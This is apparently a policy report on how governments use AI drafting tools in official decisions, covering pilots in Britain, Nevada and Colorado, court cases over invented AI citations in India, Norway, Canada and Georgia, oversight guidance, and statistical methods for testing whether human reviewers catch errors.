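In 2024 the British Home Office tested two tools that assist with asylum decisions but do not draft them. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searches official information about conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average than a comparison group, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The figures come from 429 cases that officials logged themselves, in two offices chosen because they were available.

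Technical specialists checked every summary before any official saw it, and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving does not account for the specialists' time. If the Home Office dropped the check, about one summary in 11 would reach officials with a fault. But checking a summary could take longer than the 23 minutes it saves, because a specialist has to read the transcript to find out what the summary has left out.

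Only 26 of the 60 officials in the first phase answered the survey. Of these, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information. According to the evaluation, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be about six people if the figure comes from the same survey. Similar shares of sampled decisions passed the quality check with and without the tool. Nobody interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often cannot tell what has influenced them.

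The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result. The omission also made the summaries harder to check. This is a small example of what Bovens and Zouridis describe, since the designers, who would never decide an asylum claim, determined how easily an official could verify a statement in one.

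According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, officials must still read all the evidence before they decide. The 23-minute time saving is harmless if they do so and use the summary as a refresher and a guide to the transcript, but not if some of it came from skipping pages. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these cases. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not merely organise the sources. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a campaign paper, calls for independently reviewed findings and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

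Officials who used the search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and 79 percent of those surveyed were confident that it represented the source accurately. However, only 54 percent said they would keep using it, and some saw no benefit over searching the documents themselves. Officials still had to open the full country document before relying on the tool's results.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

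Nevada's AI tool drafts decisions on appeals against unemployment benefit rulings. An official called a referee first holds a hearing by video. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software then transcribes the hearing, compares it with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision for the referee to verify. The state had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in 2024, when it announced the tool. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported a promise that the tool would cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to five minutes in some cases.

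The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75 percent. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still some weeks away because the tool had been less accurate than the state wanted. The 75 percent figure is therefore very unlikely to describe rulings that claimants had received. It may come from tests on old appeals, although the award entry does not confirm this.

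By March 2026 the agency was also saying how long referees would need to review a draft. According to its figures, the tool takes five minutes and the review adds 10 to 30, while the same work without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A simple appeal that used to take 10 minutes would now take at least 15. An appeal that used to take three hours might take 35 minutes, provided that half an hour is enough to check the draft properly. Almost all the time saved would come from long cases, which also give the referee the most to check.

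In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not collect information from all the documents. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed. The contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At that minimum, a referee who receives 20 drafts a week would have to find two wrong ones. By then the backlog that had justified the tool had subsided, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published results from live use.

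The error rates from asylum and unemployment cases may not carry over to inspections, because those case files consist largely of what people said, whereas an inspection file also contains photographs and measurements. Another difference is that a Nevada referee has heard the evidence in person, usually from both sides, while the official who signs a fine may never have seen the premises. Inspectorates also need to count the time spent on checking.

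### From writing to checking

The Colorado trial most directly measured what happens when officials edit text they used to write. Eight officials worked through old unemployment claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. They drafted follow-up questions rather than decisions. They would normally send these questions to a claimant or a former employer to settle disputed facts. The tool suggested topics, the official picked some or added her own, and the tool then drafted the questions.

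The tool saved an average of four seconds per case, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It sped up some easy cases, but in complex ones the officials spent the time they had saved on editing. Quality assurance colleagues, who did not know which questions came from which week, found no difference in average quality. Yet all eight officials called the tool useful and half believed that it saved time, so an authority that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that the tool worked.

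The officials edited most of the drafts, using 22 percent unedited and discarding about 1 percent, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the unedited ones. This is encouraging, but the trial lasted a few months at most, and the officials knew that researchers were recording their edits. Nevada state senator Skip Daly fears what happens later: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Only continuing to measure edits after the novelty has worn off would show whether he is right.

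Staff elsewhere describe clearer gains. The Regulatory Policy Committee reports savings in producing its opinions but gives no figures. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied tools that transcribe social workers' conversations and turn them into case records. It interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, and almost all of them described meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) lists among these benefits less time on administration, better relationships with the people they help and better work-life balance. An inspector who no longer had to take notes could likewise pay more attention to the kitchen.

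### Drafting as a way of thinking

When officials write their own reasons for a decision, they sometimes discover that they can't justify it. They may not discover this if an AI tool drafts the reasons for them, but these pilots did not measure whether that happens.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's tool produces acceptable first drafts of routine documents and does well at what the committee calls "the mechanical parts of writing". It cannot identify the critical weaknesses in an assessment or judge whether the assumptions are defensible in context. This suggests that staff lose little by leaving the drafting to software if they have already found the weaknesses. If they start from the draft, they have to notice what its argument is missing, and they may stop looking once the text reads like a finished opinion.

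In the Colorado design, the official has more to think about before she sees a draft, because she has to choose the topics first. Four of the eight officials said the tool often or sometimes suggested topics they might have missed. So a tool can also prompt officials to think, particularly if it offers questions while they can still investigate.

### How new officials learn

New staff may benefit most from these tools. Two Colorado officials said the tool often helped them find new topics. When these two worked without it, reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' questions, but when they used it, that preference disappeared. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools could help inexperienced staff, especially when an agency has to hire many people quickly. However, the result comes from only two people, and the researchers grouped them by what they said about the tool, not by years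 of service.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a larger effect from a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about American benefit programmes. In a randomised trial, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains in the most difficult situations. It also made dense policy manuals easier to learn from. However, use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

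These results measure how well officials work with the tool, not how well they would manage if it failed or was wrong. Junior officials who have only edited drafts may not develop the judgement needed to check them. Their supervisors learned by writing hundreds of decisions and having them sent back. None of these trials ran long enough to test this, since each phase of the Home Office pilots lasted about two months. An authority could test it cheaply by having new staff write some decisions without the tool each month and comparing the results over a year or two.

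Training these tools may also require people who can write. The Colorado model was trained on 46,000 examples based on experienced officials' questions. If everyone starts from an AI draft, later versions will have to learn from text that an earlier version largely wrote.

### Higher quotas

Suppose an official takes two hours to write a decision, so she completes four in an eight-hour day. With a drafting tool, she spends an hour editing and half an hour checking the text against the file, so she completes about five. If her managers count only the editing time, they will expect eight, and she will have no time to check the file. These figures are invented, but the temptation to judge such tools by speed alone is real. Magesh and colleagues report that vendors' demonstrations in their project focused almost entirely on speed, and British councils also tended to evaluate transcription tools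 for efficiency rather than for their effect on people receiving care.

None of these pilots measured what happens when an authority raises its targets, but the Colorado trial suggests that more time may help officials. Reviewers compared the questions officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had actually sent in the same cases. They preferred the trial versions 56 percent of the time and the originals 26 percent. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or may have tried harder because researchers were watching. It may also have helped that they had no backlog to clear and could see all the relevant information in one place. An authority might therefore improve its decisions by giving officials more time and a clearer display of case information, without buying a drafting tool.

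Some regulators are adopting AI slowly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) says that staff at the British regulator are under no general instruction to use AI. The regulator had set aside £60,000 for the year and was testing a few text tools on low-risk tasks. Its inspectors are therefore less likely to face a quota based on savings that nobody has yet measured.

### Who takes the blame

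According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study accept full responsibility for what the transcription tools produce but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate case notes. This is a warning, and the study did not count how many staff had been disciplined.

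A social worker can compare the record with her memory of the conversation, but the head of department who signs the bakery's fine has no such memory. She could have opened the file, so she shares the blame. However, if her managers left her no time to do so and someone else wrote the prompt that caused the note about defrosting to be left out, disciplining her alone would not prevent the next official from signing the same error.

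Bovens and Zouridis asked in 2002 to whom system designers are accountable for how they turn laws into software. For drafting tools, an authority could start by recording who approves each change to the prompt and when. If a decision later proves wrong because the draft omitted a fact, the authority could then check whether the official had access to that fact and whether drafts produced with the same prompt omitted similar facts in other cases.

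## Cases in which official documents relied on unchecked AI text

Taxpayers, applicants and journalists discovered most of the publicly known faulty texts by noticing something that could not be true. The best-documented cases come from Indian tax and customs offices, where officers cited judgments that do not exist.

### KMG Wires and the three missing judgments

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of 30.9 million rupees. In March 2025 an officer of the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which deals with taxpayers online, raised the figure to 279.1 million. According to the Bombay High Court's order, reproduced in Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025), the officer disallowed 21.6 million rupees of purchases because a supplier had supposedly not answered a request for information. The officer also added 226.6 million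 rupees for loans from the company's directors, including money they had lent before the year began, and cited three judgments in support.

The supplier had in fact answered. It received a notice dated 4 March that gave it until 5 March, and on 8 March it sent about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. The officer signed the assessment 19 days later. The three judgments do not exist. According to the company, several high courts have ruled the other way.

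The officer could have found the first error by opening the reply and the second by looking up the judgments. The company found both only after the assessment because the officer had never sent a notice proposing to tax the loans or shown how the amount was calculated.

The officer's use of AI in this case is an inference. The judges wrote that officials who decide cases must not rely "blindly" on AI results, but they also said the officer had to show where the judgments came from. The department called the references an error and apologised for overlooking the supplier's reply. Live Law's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* (2025) reports as fact that the officer relied on AI-generated case law. AI use is the most likely explanation for the three invented judgments, but the officer could have overlooked the reply without using AI.

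In October 2025 the court set aside the assessment, the tax demand and a related penalty notice, even though the company had an ordinary appeal pending. The court did not decide whether the tax was due. The officer had to start again with a proper notice, hold a personal hearing, address all the company's arguments and give at least seven days' warning of any judgment the new assessment would cite. The seven-day rule is a safeguard that takes officials little effort, because it lets the taxpayer, who has the strongest motive, check the citations. It would help a small trader without a lawyer much less.

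Two weeks before the ruling, the department issued a correction for the missing judgments but insisted that the amount was right. If the amount could stand without the judgments, the department had probably relied little on them to calculate it.

### Later rulings and instructions in India

Two days after the Bombay ruling, a customs officer in Surat imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The Gujarat High Court upheld the penalty in January 2026. Gadiya then told the Supreme Court of India that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles the officer cited. Justice Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, writes that the Court checked each one. Some did not exist or had false citations, and others were real but did not support the officer's points. The Court concluded from these findings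 that the officer had used AI, and the government's lawyer did not contest it.

The Court set the penalty aside in September 2026 without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. It relied on its own ruling from earlier in 2026 that a decision based on invented AI material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. A different officer of the same rank must decide the case afresh, and the Court left any disciplinary action to the first officer's employer.

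This rule is easy to apply because a court does not have to guess what influenced the official. It also gives every official a strong reason to look up citations. But one false reference on a minor point can undo a correct penalty, and the public then pays for a second procedure. The rule also offers little to someone like the baker, whose draft cites a real section.

The clearest evidence of AI use comes from another Gujarat case, about goods and services tax, in which the officer admitted it. Thyagarajan reports in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* that the officer told the court he had drafted an order with AI and cited judgments that were irrelevant or did not exist. He apologised and said that he was on probation and inexperienced, and that he had since taken a course on using AI in drafting. Inexperience is a plausible cause, since junior officials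 may not recognise odd citations, but it is also the explanation most likely to win leniency.

The court raised the problem on 13 August 2026, and on 18 August the tax authority issued statewide instructions under which AI may only assist the person who decides. The instructions cover statutes, rules and circulars as well as judgments. On 20 August the court declared that any breach would be contempt. The threat should discourage unchecked citations, but it will have less effect on breaches that leave no visible sign, such as adopting a draft's view of the facts without opening the file.

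In Amritsar, tax officials sent the company SRO India a notice asking it to respond to a proposed demand. Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* reports that an annexure still contained an AI tool's suggestions for improving the text. The High Court of Punjab and Haryana found that officials had prepared the notice with AI and set it aside. The leftover suggestions are better evidence than a false citation that nobody read the text before it went out, because an official needs a legal database to discover an invented judgment but only had to read this notice to the end to see the suggestions.

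In a later Bombay High Court case, a customs order against the company Quanta Logistics also cited non-existent judgments. Joshi, in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, reports that the department agreed to withdraw the order. Jha (2026), in *AI-Generated Judgments*, adds that the customs commissioner has eight weeks to decide again. The court noted concerns about AI, but the parties settled the matter by consent, so the use of AI is again only an inference.

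### The school report in Tromsø

Tromsø kommune (2025), a municipality in northern Norway, proposed in February 2025 to consolidate its 35 schools and 84 kindergartens into fewer, larger ones. It said the proposal was based on research, the experience of other municipalities and extensive analysis of local conditions. The proposal concerned general policy rather than an individual case, and the municipal council would have to decide on it after a public consultation.

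In March 2025, the local newspaper iTromsø exposed false sources in a report by Tromsø municipality, according to the newspaper's own account (iTromsø, 2026). Some of the research cited did not exist. The staff who wrote the report and the managers who approved it should have noticed this before publication. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the municipality's chief executive then admitted that staff had used AI in preparing the evidence. The municipality halted the consultation, and the director responsible for schools left her post. She said that leaders have to take responsibility for errors in their area.

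The consultancy PwC reviewed the case and found no grounds to say that the invented sources had affected the proposal's conclusion. The council had already decided in principle in 2021 to have fewer, larger schools. PwC added that the errors could still damage trust in the municipality.

PwC found that the AI's invented research did not change the result. If that is because the council had already chosen a direction, real research might not have made much difference either. But the 2021 decision did not settle which schools should close, a choice that depends on local facts such as distances and pupil numbers. iTromsø built its own AI detector and concluded that central parts of the report were generic AI text without local analysis. Such detectors make mistakes, so the chief executive's admission is firmer evidence that staff used AI. It is less certain how much the generated text replaced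 local analysis.

In autumn 2025 the newspaper won a ruling that chat logs fall under Norway's freedom of information law. It received several hundred pages and reported that they showed poor control over how staff used ChatGPT.

### A Canadian refusal with the wrong job

Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to a biomedical researcher because her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The refusal letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026), citing the Toronto Star, reports that she had never done this work or mentioned it in her application.

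Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Star's report that the department's letter included a notice disclosing the use of generative AI. According to the notice, an officer had verified all generated content, and AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. The officer could have found the error by comparing one paragraph with the application, and the applicant noticed it as soon as she read the letter.

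Her lawyer said the AI had "hallucinated" the job description, but according to the immigration website Moving2Canada (2026), the department had used a different occupation code from the one in her application. If someone entered the wrong code, the AI may have accurately described the wrong occupation, much as the bakery draft relied on a genuine offence by another company. A better model would then have made the same mistake. The lawyer said he would love to see what the officer saw, and a decision record containing the input and the unedited text would probably show him.

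The notice also appears to conflict with the department's policy. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a government briefing on AI in immigration decisions, says the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". Either the policy changed, or the department does not count writing part of a refusal as supporting the decision.

An applicant can ask the department to reconsider the refusal or challenge it in the Federal Court. Under the approach in *Haghshenas*, she would not have to prove what the AI did, because the record does not support a refusal based on duties she never claimed.

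### What 1,974 chat sessions reveal

An error led people to ask about AI in the Indian, Norwegian and Canadian cases, but in Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, a journalist started from the chat logs. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot transcripts connected with lawmaking. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, gave Hsieh his entire ChatGPT history from November 2023 to September 2026, which contained 1,974 sessions. The texts Hsieh examined included local laws and policies, which apply to everyone, so no inspected party was waiting for a decision. The logs still show how an official handled drafts when he did not expect anyone to read his chats.

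On 23 December 2025, Spell pasted another county's proposed data centre rules into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March, after one member praised the work and said they did not know who had done it. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the ordinance restricted large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, although Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The phrase may have come from the other county's rules. Anyone who compared the ordinance with the city's zoning code could have caught the error.

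The city had also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell says this ordinance may not have needed one. He learned of the omission from a local environmental group. The same day, while drafting an email to the group, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing (2026) in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

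Other texts took even less work, according to the findings summarised in AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. When ChatGPT offered to expand a draft ordinance on protecting the water supply, add a list of fees and write a staff guide, Spell answered "yes" each time. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a 25-dollar annual fee in the package should have been a one-time charge.

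Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. The logs do not rule this out, since an official could have spent an hour reading a printout after a three-minute session, and four days is enough time to check a short policy. But the missing zone and the wrong fee show that any review missed errors that the zoning code or a call to the superintendent would have revealed. The logs are most informative alongside the final text and the knowledge of the staff who have to apply it.

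Logs can also be used to clear an official of suspicion. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes records from Everett, where an employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protection and asked which policy questions the city should consider. Such a request leaves the official to find the answers. Everett had redacted some chats because they contained confidential information, and an inspectorate would need to do the same with its logs. Spell's history came from a free personal-style account, and an export from such an account cannot prove that nobody deleted a session beforehand.

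### Why the visible failures are a biased sample

These cases prove that officials can issue false text despite training, supervision or a notice promising human verification. They do not reveal how often this happens. The number of failures that become public is roughly

V = N × e × d,

where N is the number of documents that officials drafted with AI, e is the share with a serious error and d is the chance that someone discovers the error and makes it public. Suppose N is 100,000 and five cases reach the press. The error rate could be 1 in 10,000 with half of the errors coming to light, or 1 in 100 with only one error in 200 coming to light. Both give five cases, but they describe 10 and 1,000 faulty documents. No Indian tax authority appears to have published N, though Verma (2026), in *Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration*, calls AI "an operational reality" in the field. In the United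 States, over 40 percent of public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, according to polling that Transformer cites.

The chance of discovery also varies with the type of error. Invented citations are easy to find because anyone with access to a legal database can search for the judgment, and the authority can't easily explain away a failed search. Omitted facts are harder to find because the text contains nothing to look up. Suppose 10 drafts contain an invented citation and 40 omit a decisive fact, and outsiders discover half of the first group and one in 20 of the second. The public would hear of five invented citations and two omissions, although omissions were four times as common. Poor judgement may be even harder to detect, because a decision that imposes an excessive fine can be lawful and well written.

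Errors are also more likely to come to light when a lot of money is at stake. KMG Wires was fighting an increase of 248 million rupees in its taxable income and Gadiya a penalty of over four billion, so both could justify paying lawyers to check every reference. Few people would do that for a fine of 3,000 euros. The known cases also depend on which governments release their records. Some refused Hsieh's requests, many were still searching, and a few sent screenshots of a handful of chats. Kingsland became the best-known example because Spell handed over everything, and his habits may be no worse than those of officials who refused.

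Changes in the number of reported cases will be hard to interpret. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, one invented judgment can be enough to overturn an Indian order, so lawyers have more reason to look for invented judgments and may find more even if officials become more careful. Better models could lower the number of reported cases. The best ones already rarely invent statutes in some tests, so newspapers may soon have fewer false citations to report, even if drafts still omit details such as notes about defrosting.

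## Official guidance and ways to check that human review works

Most government guidance on AI calls for a person to review the output, but an agency can usually comply without finding out whether that person catches errors. If the agency waits for courts and newspapers to expose its mistakes, it will hear mostly about false citations. To learn how often its officials sign drafts with other errors, it has to test the officials or re-examine their decisions.

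### What governments tell agencies to do

Canada has the most detailed rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments and covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples, including summaries that help an officer decide on eligibility and systems that recommend options. The directive also protects businesses, so it could cover an incorporated bakery, which Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not.

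The guide also lists "drafting documents" as out of scope because it does not affect anyone's rights. A penalty notice clearly affects rights. It is less clear whether the guide covers a tool that only writes the letter after an officer has decided, as may have happened to the biomedical researcher whose refusal described the wrong job.

Departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 mitigation questions up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points deducts 15 percent from the system's risk score. For example, a drafting tool with 90 risk points has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high impact). The deduction would lower its score to 76.5 points, or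 45 percent, which is Level II (moderate impact).

The 2023 version of the directive requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. A fine that a business can appeal and recover might count as moderate and reversible, in which case the directive would not require an official to make the final decision, though other law might. A department that does not know the answer to a question on the questionnaire must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk makes the system look safer.

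Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above, and departments must train staff and monitor outcomes. None of these requirements establishes how many errors officers catch. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposed that, for higher-level systems, humans review recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness", and that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and each time a human overrides the system. Such a record would be useful, but it would contain only the errors that someone noticed. Canada amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as improving testing, monitoring and senior accountability, but doesn't mention any measure of how well officers review recommendations.

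In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. According to National Law Review, agencies must ensure human oversight through training and safeguards for intervention, offer remedies or appeals, and stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. They can waive a requirement, but must publish the waiver and a justification.

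A tool whose proposed fines officials nearly always sign should count as high-impact. An agency that claims the official's own assessment is the principal basis for a fine would need to prove that she made one. The memorandum also requires testing before use, but an agency could meet that requirement with good results for the tool without learning anything about how well officials review its proposals.

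The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure, adopted a recommendation on algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement in December 2024. Its subject is the closest to inspections, but it is only advisory. It recommends that agencies assess the risks, train the staff who use the tools and tell people when a tool provided a meaningful basis for an enforcement action. With that notice, the baker would at least know to ask about the tool. But the recommendation does not require agencies to prove that trained staff find errors.

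New Zealand's guidance comes closest to requiring such proof. The Ministry for Regulation tells regulators to review periodically how the system performs and how human reviewers engage with its output, but gives no method or pass mark. A regulator could truthfully tick the checklist items on defined points for human review and audit trails even if its officials signed drafts unread. The ministry considers AI most suitable for lower-risk work that involves no statutory decision, such as checking applications for missing information, and drafting fines goes well beyond that.

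Data protection authorities give more detail on what good review involves. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the British regulator expects human involvement to be active rather than token. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the Dutch regulator wants reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Under this standard, a reviewer in the bakery case would be expected to consider the defrosting. But reviewers can still overlook such factors even when they have every opportunity to consider them.

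Researchers have not filled the gap either. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without stating who should review, what evidence they should use and what authority they should have to overrule. The governance research it reviewed measured neither oversight nor redress.

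### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies then give faulty tools undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who checks the output. When an error gets through, the agency and its supplier can blame that official. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly warns that inadequate oversight may worsen the impact on the people concerned.

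Suppose the food authority knows that its tool leaves out notes about circumstances, but launches it anyway because a head of department reviews every draft. The authority is then using her review to justify a tool it should have repaired.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The justification would then need public review and approval.

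*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for officials besides correcting errors, including protecting people's dignity and giving them someone to hold accountable. A test that counts only the errors an official catches would miss the value of having someone listen to the person affected. But a fine for another company's offence is still wrong even if a courteous official takes responsibility for it, so catching errors seems to be the least an authority should expect from review.

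In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around that fact, as democracies do with officials they do not fully trust. His proposal is closer to another way of acting on Green's argument than to a rejection of it. It suits inspectorates, whose decisions can already be reviewed by superiors, on appeal and in court, and which could assign some of the checking to people other than the signing official.

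A more practical objection is that authorities seldom have proof that their existing decisions are sound. If officials who write alone make more mistakes than officials who check drafts, waiting a long time for evidence harms the public. This is a strong reason not to demand perfection, but authorities can still test both procedures on the same cases. Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in child protection shows that a serious test is possible even where the stakes are high. Requiring public approval for every small tool may be excessive, though. For a tool that drafts minor warnings, publishing the test results could be enough.

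Evidence gathered before launch also goes out of date. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, a system that passes inspection may behave differently after its model or document store changes. The authority therefore has to repeat its measurements while the tool is in use.

### Measuring what gets through

If a share e of drafts is wrong in a way that could change the outcome, and reviewers catch a share d of those, the share of decisions issued wrong is

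e(1 − d).

If the tool writes 10,000 drafts a year and 4% are wrong (e = 4%), it produces 400 wrong drafts. If reviewers catch 60% of these (d = 60%), they catch 240, and the authority issues 160 wrong decisions. Either lowering e to 3% or raising d to 70% would reduce that number to 120. The authority can therefore compare the cost of a better prompt with the cost of more review time. It has to count separately the sound drafts that reviewers spoil.

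To measure d, an authority can have a tester insert one known error into each of a set of sound drafts and mix them in with the officials' ordinary work. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software must block every planted draft from being issued, even if an official signs it.

If officials catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of d is 80 percent. With only 50 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 67 to 89 percent. For an authority with 400 wrong drafts a year, this range corresponds to between about 45 and 130 wrong decisions a year. For the whole interval to lie above 70 percent, officials would have to catch at least 42 of the 50 errors.

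Officials can have a high overall catch rate and still miss many errors of one type. Suppose an authority tests them with 50 planted errors, of which 25 are invented citations and 25 are omitted facts. If they catch all the invented citations but only 15 of the omissions, their overall catch rate is 80 percent, but their rate for omissions is only 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 77 percent. The authority should report the rate for each type separately, and plant more omissions if it wants a more precise estimate for them.

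Planted errors are only useful if they resemble real ones. If a tester changes 9 degrees to 90, officials will catch it easily and the test will overstate how well they review. Planted errors also have to be rare, because people look harder when they find errors often. Fifty spread across 10,000 drafts would hardly change how often officials encounter errors, but fifty in one week would. Officials should know that the authority runs such tests, and managers should use the results mainly to improve the procedure. If managers punish every miss, officials may concentrate on finding planted errors and neglect their cases, or warn each other about the tests.

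This method does not reveal how many real decisions are wrong. For that, the authority can draw a random sample of issued decisions, including ones that nobody appealed, and have someone else examine them again. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n decisions is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1 percent, the probability of finding no errors first drops below 5 percent at 299 decisions. An authority would therefore need to check about 299 decisions and find no errors to say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. For a rate of 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000. If it finds five errors in 299 decisions, its estimated error rate is 1.7 percent, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.9 percent.

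The re-examiner should start from the original file and note her own conclusions before reading the decision. Otherwise, she may accept the same omission the first official did. She will also miss some errors. If she catches only 80 percent of them, finding none in 299 decisions supports a claim that the error rate is below 1.25 percent, not 1 percent. A second re-examiner could repeat some of the cases to measure how often the two disagree. At 45 minutes per case, one round of 299 takes about 224 hours, or 28 working days.

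The authority can also combine the two methods to estimate the tool's own error rate. If re-examination finds that 1.6 percent of decisions are wrong, and officials catch 60 percent of planted errors, the tool's error rate is about 1.6 / 0.4 = 4 percent. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The authority could check the estimate by re-examining some unedited drafts.

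### Why the easy statistics mislead

Edit rates, review times and appeal rates each have a use, but none measures accuracy. Managers will be tempted to rely on them because software can record them easily.

If officials edit 5 percent of drafts, they may be correcting nearly all the serious errors or only changing punctuation. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of review, since correcting one digit in a company number may matter more to the business concerned than rewriting three paragraphs. The authority should at least count changes to facts, law, measures and style separately.

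Review times can show that an official barely looked at a long file. But four minutes may be enough for a one-page file, and a draft may stay open for an hour while the official is at lunch. If managers set a minimum time, officials will soon learn to leave drafts open until it has passed.

The appeal rate can fall when decisions improve, but also when well-written reasons discourage people from appealing. Suppose an authority issues 160 wrong decisions and one in ten of the affected businesses appeals, so it receives 16 appeals. The next year it issues 300 wrong decisions, but only one in twenty of the affected businesses appeals. The authority receives 15 appeals and may think its work has improved, although it made nearly twice as many errors.

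These figures are better used to decide which decisions to check more closely. If an official signs long files within a minute and never changes a fact, the authority should re-examine more of her cases. It should keep those cases out of the random sample, because cases picked for looking suspicious would distort the estimate of the overall error rate.

### Logs and version comparison

Ofsted plans to save both the unedited draft and the inspector's version, which would let an auditor see what changed. To trace an error to its source, she also needs the original notes, the facts the tool extracted, the passages it retrieved and the versions of the model and the prompt. In the bakery case, she would find the defrosting in the notes but not in the extracted facts. She would then know that the error arose before drafting began and that better drafting instructions would not have prevented it.

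The log should also record which documents the official opened, what she concluded before seeing the draft, and why she accepted or rejected each proposed measure. It can prove that she never opened a document, though not that she understood the ones she did open.

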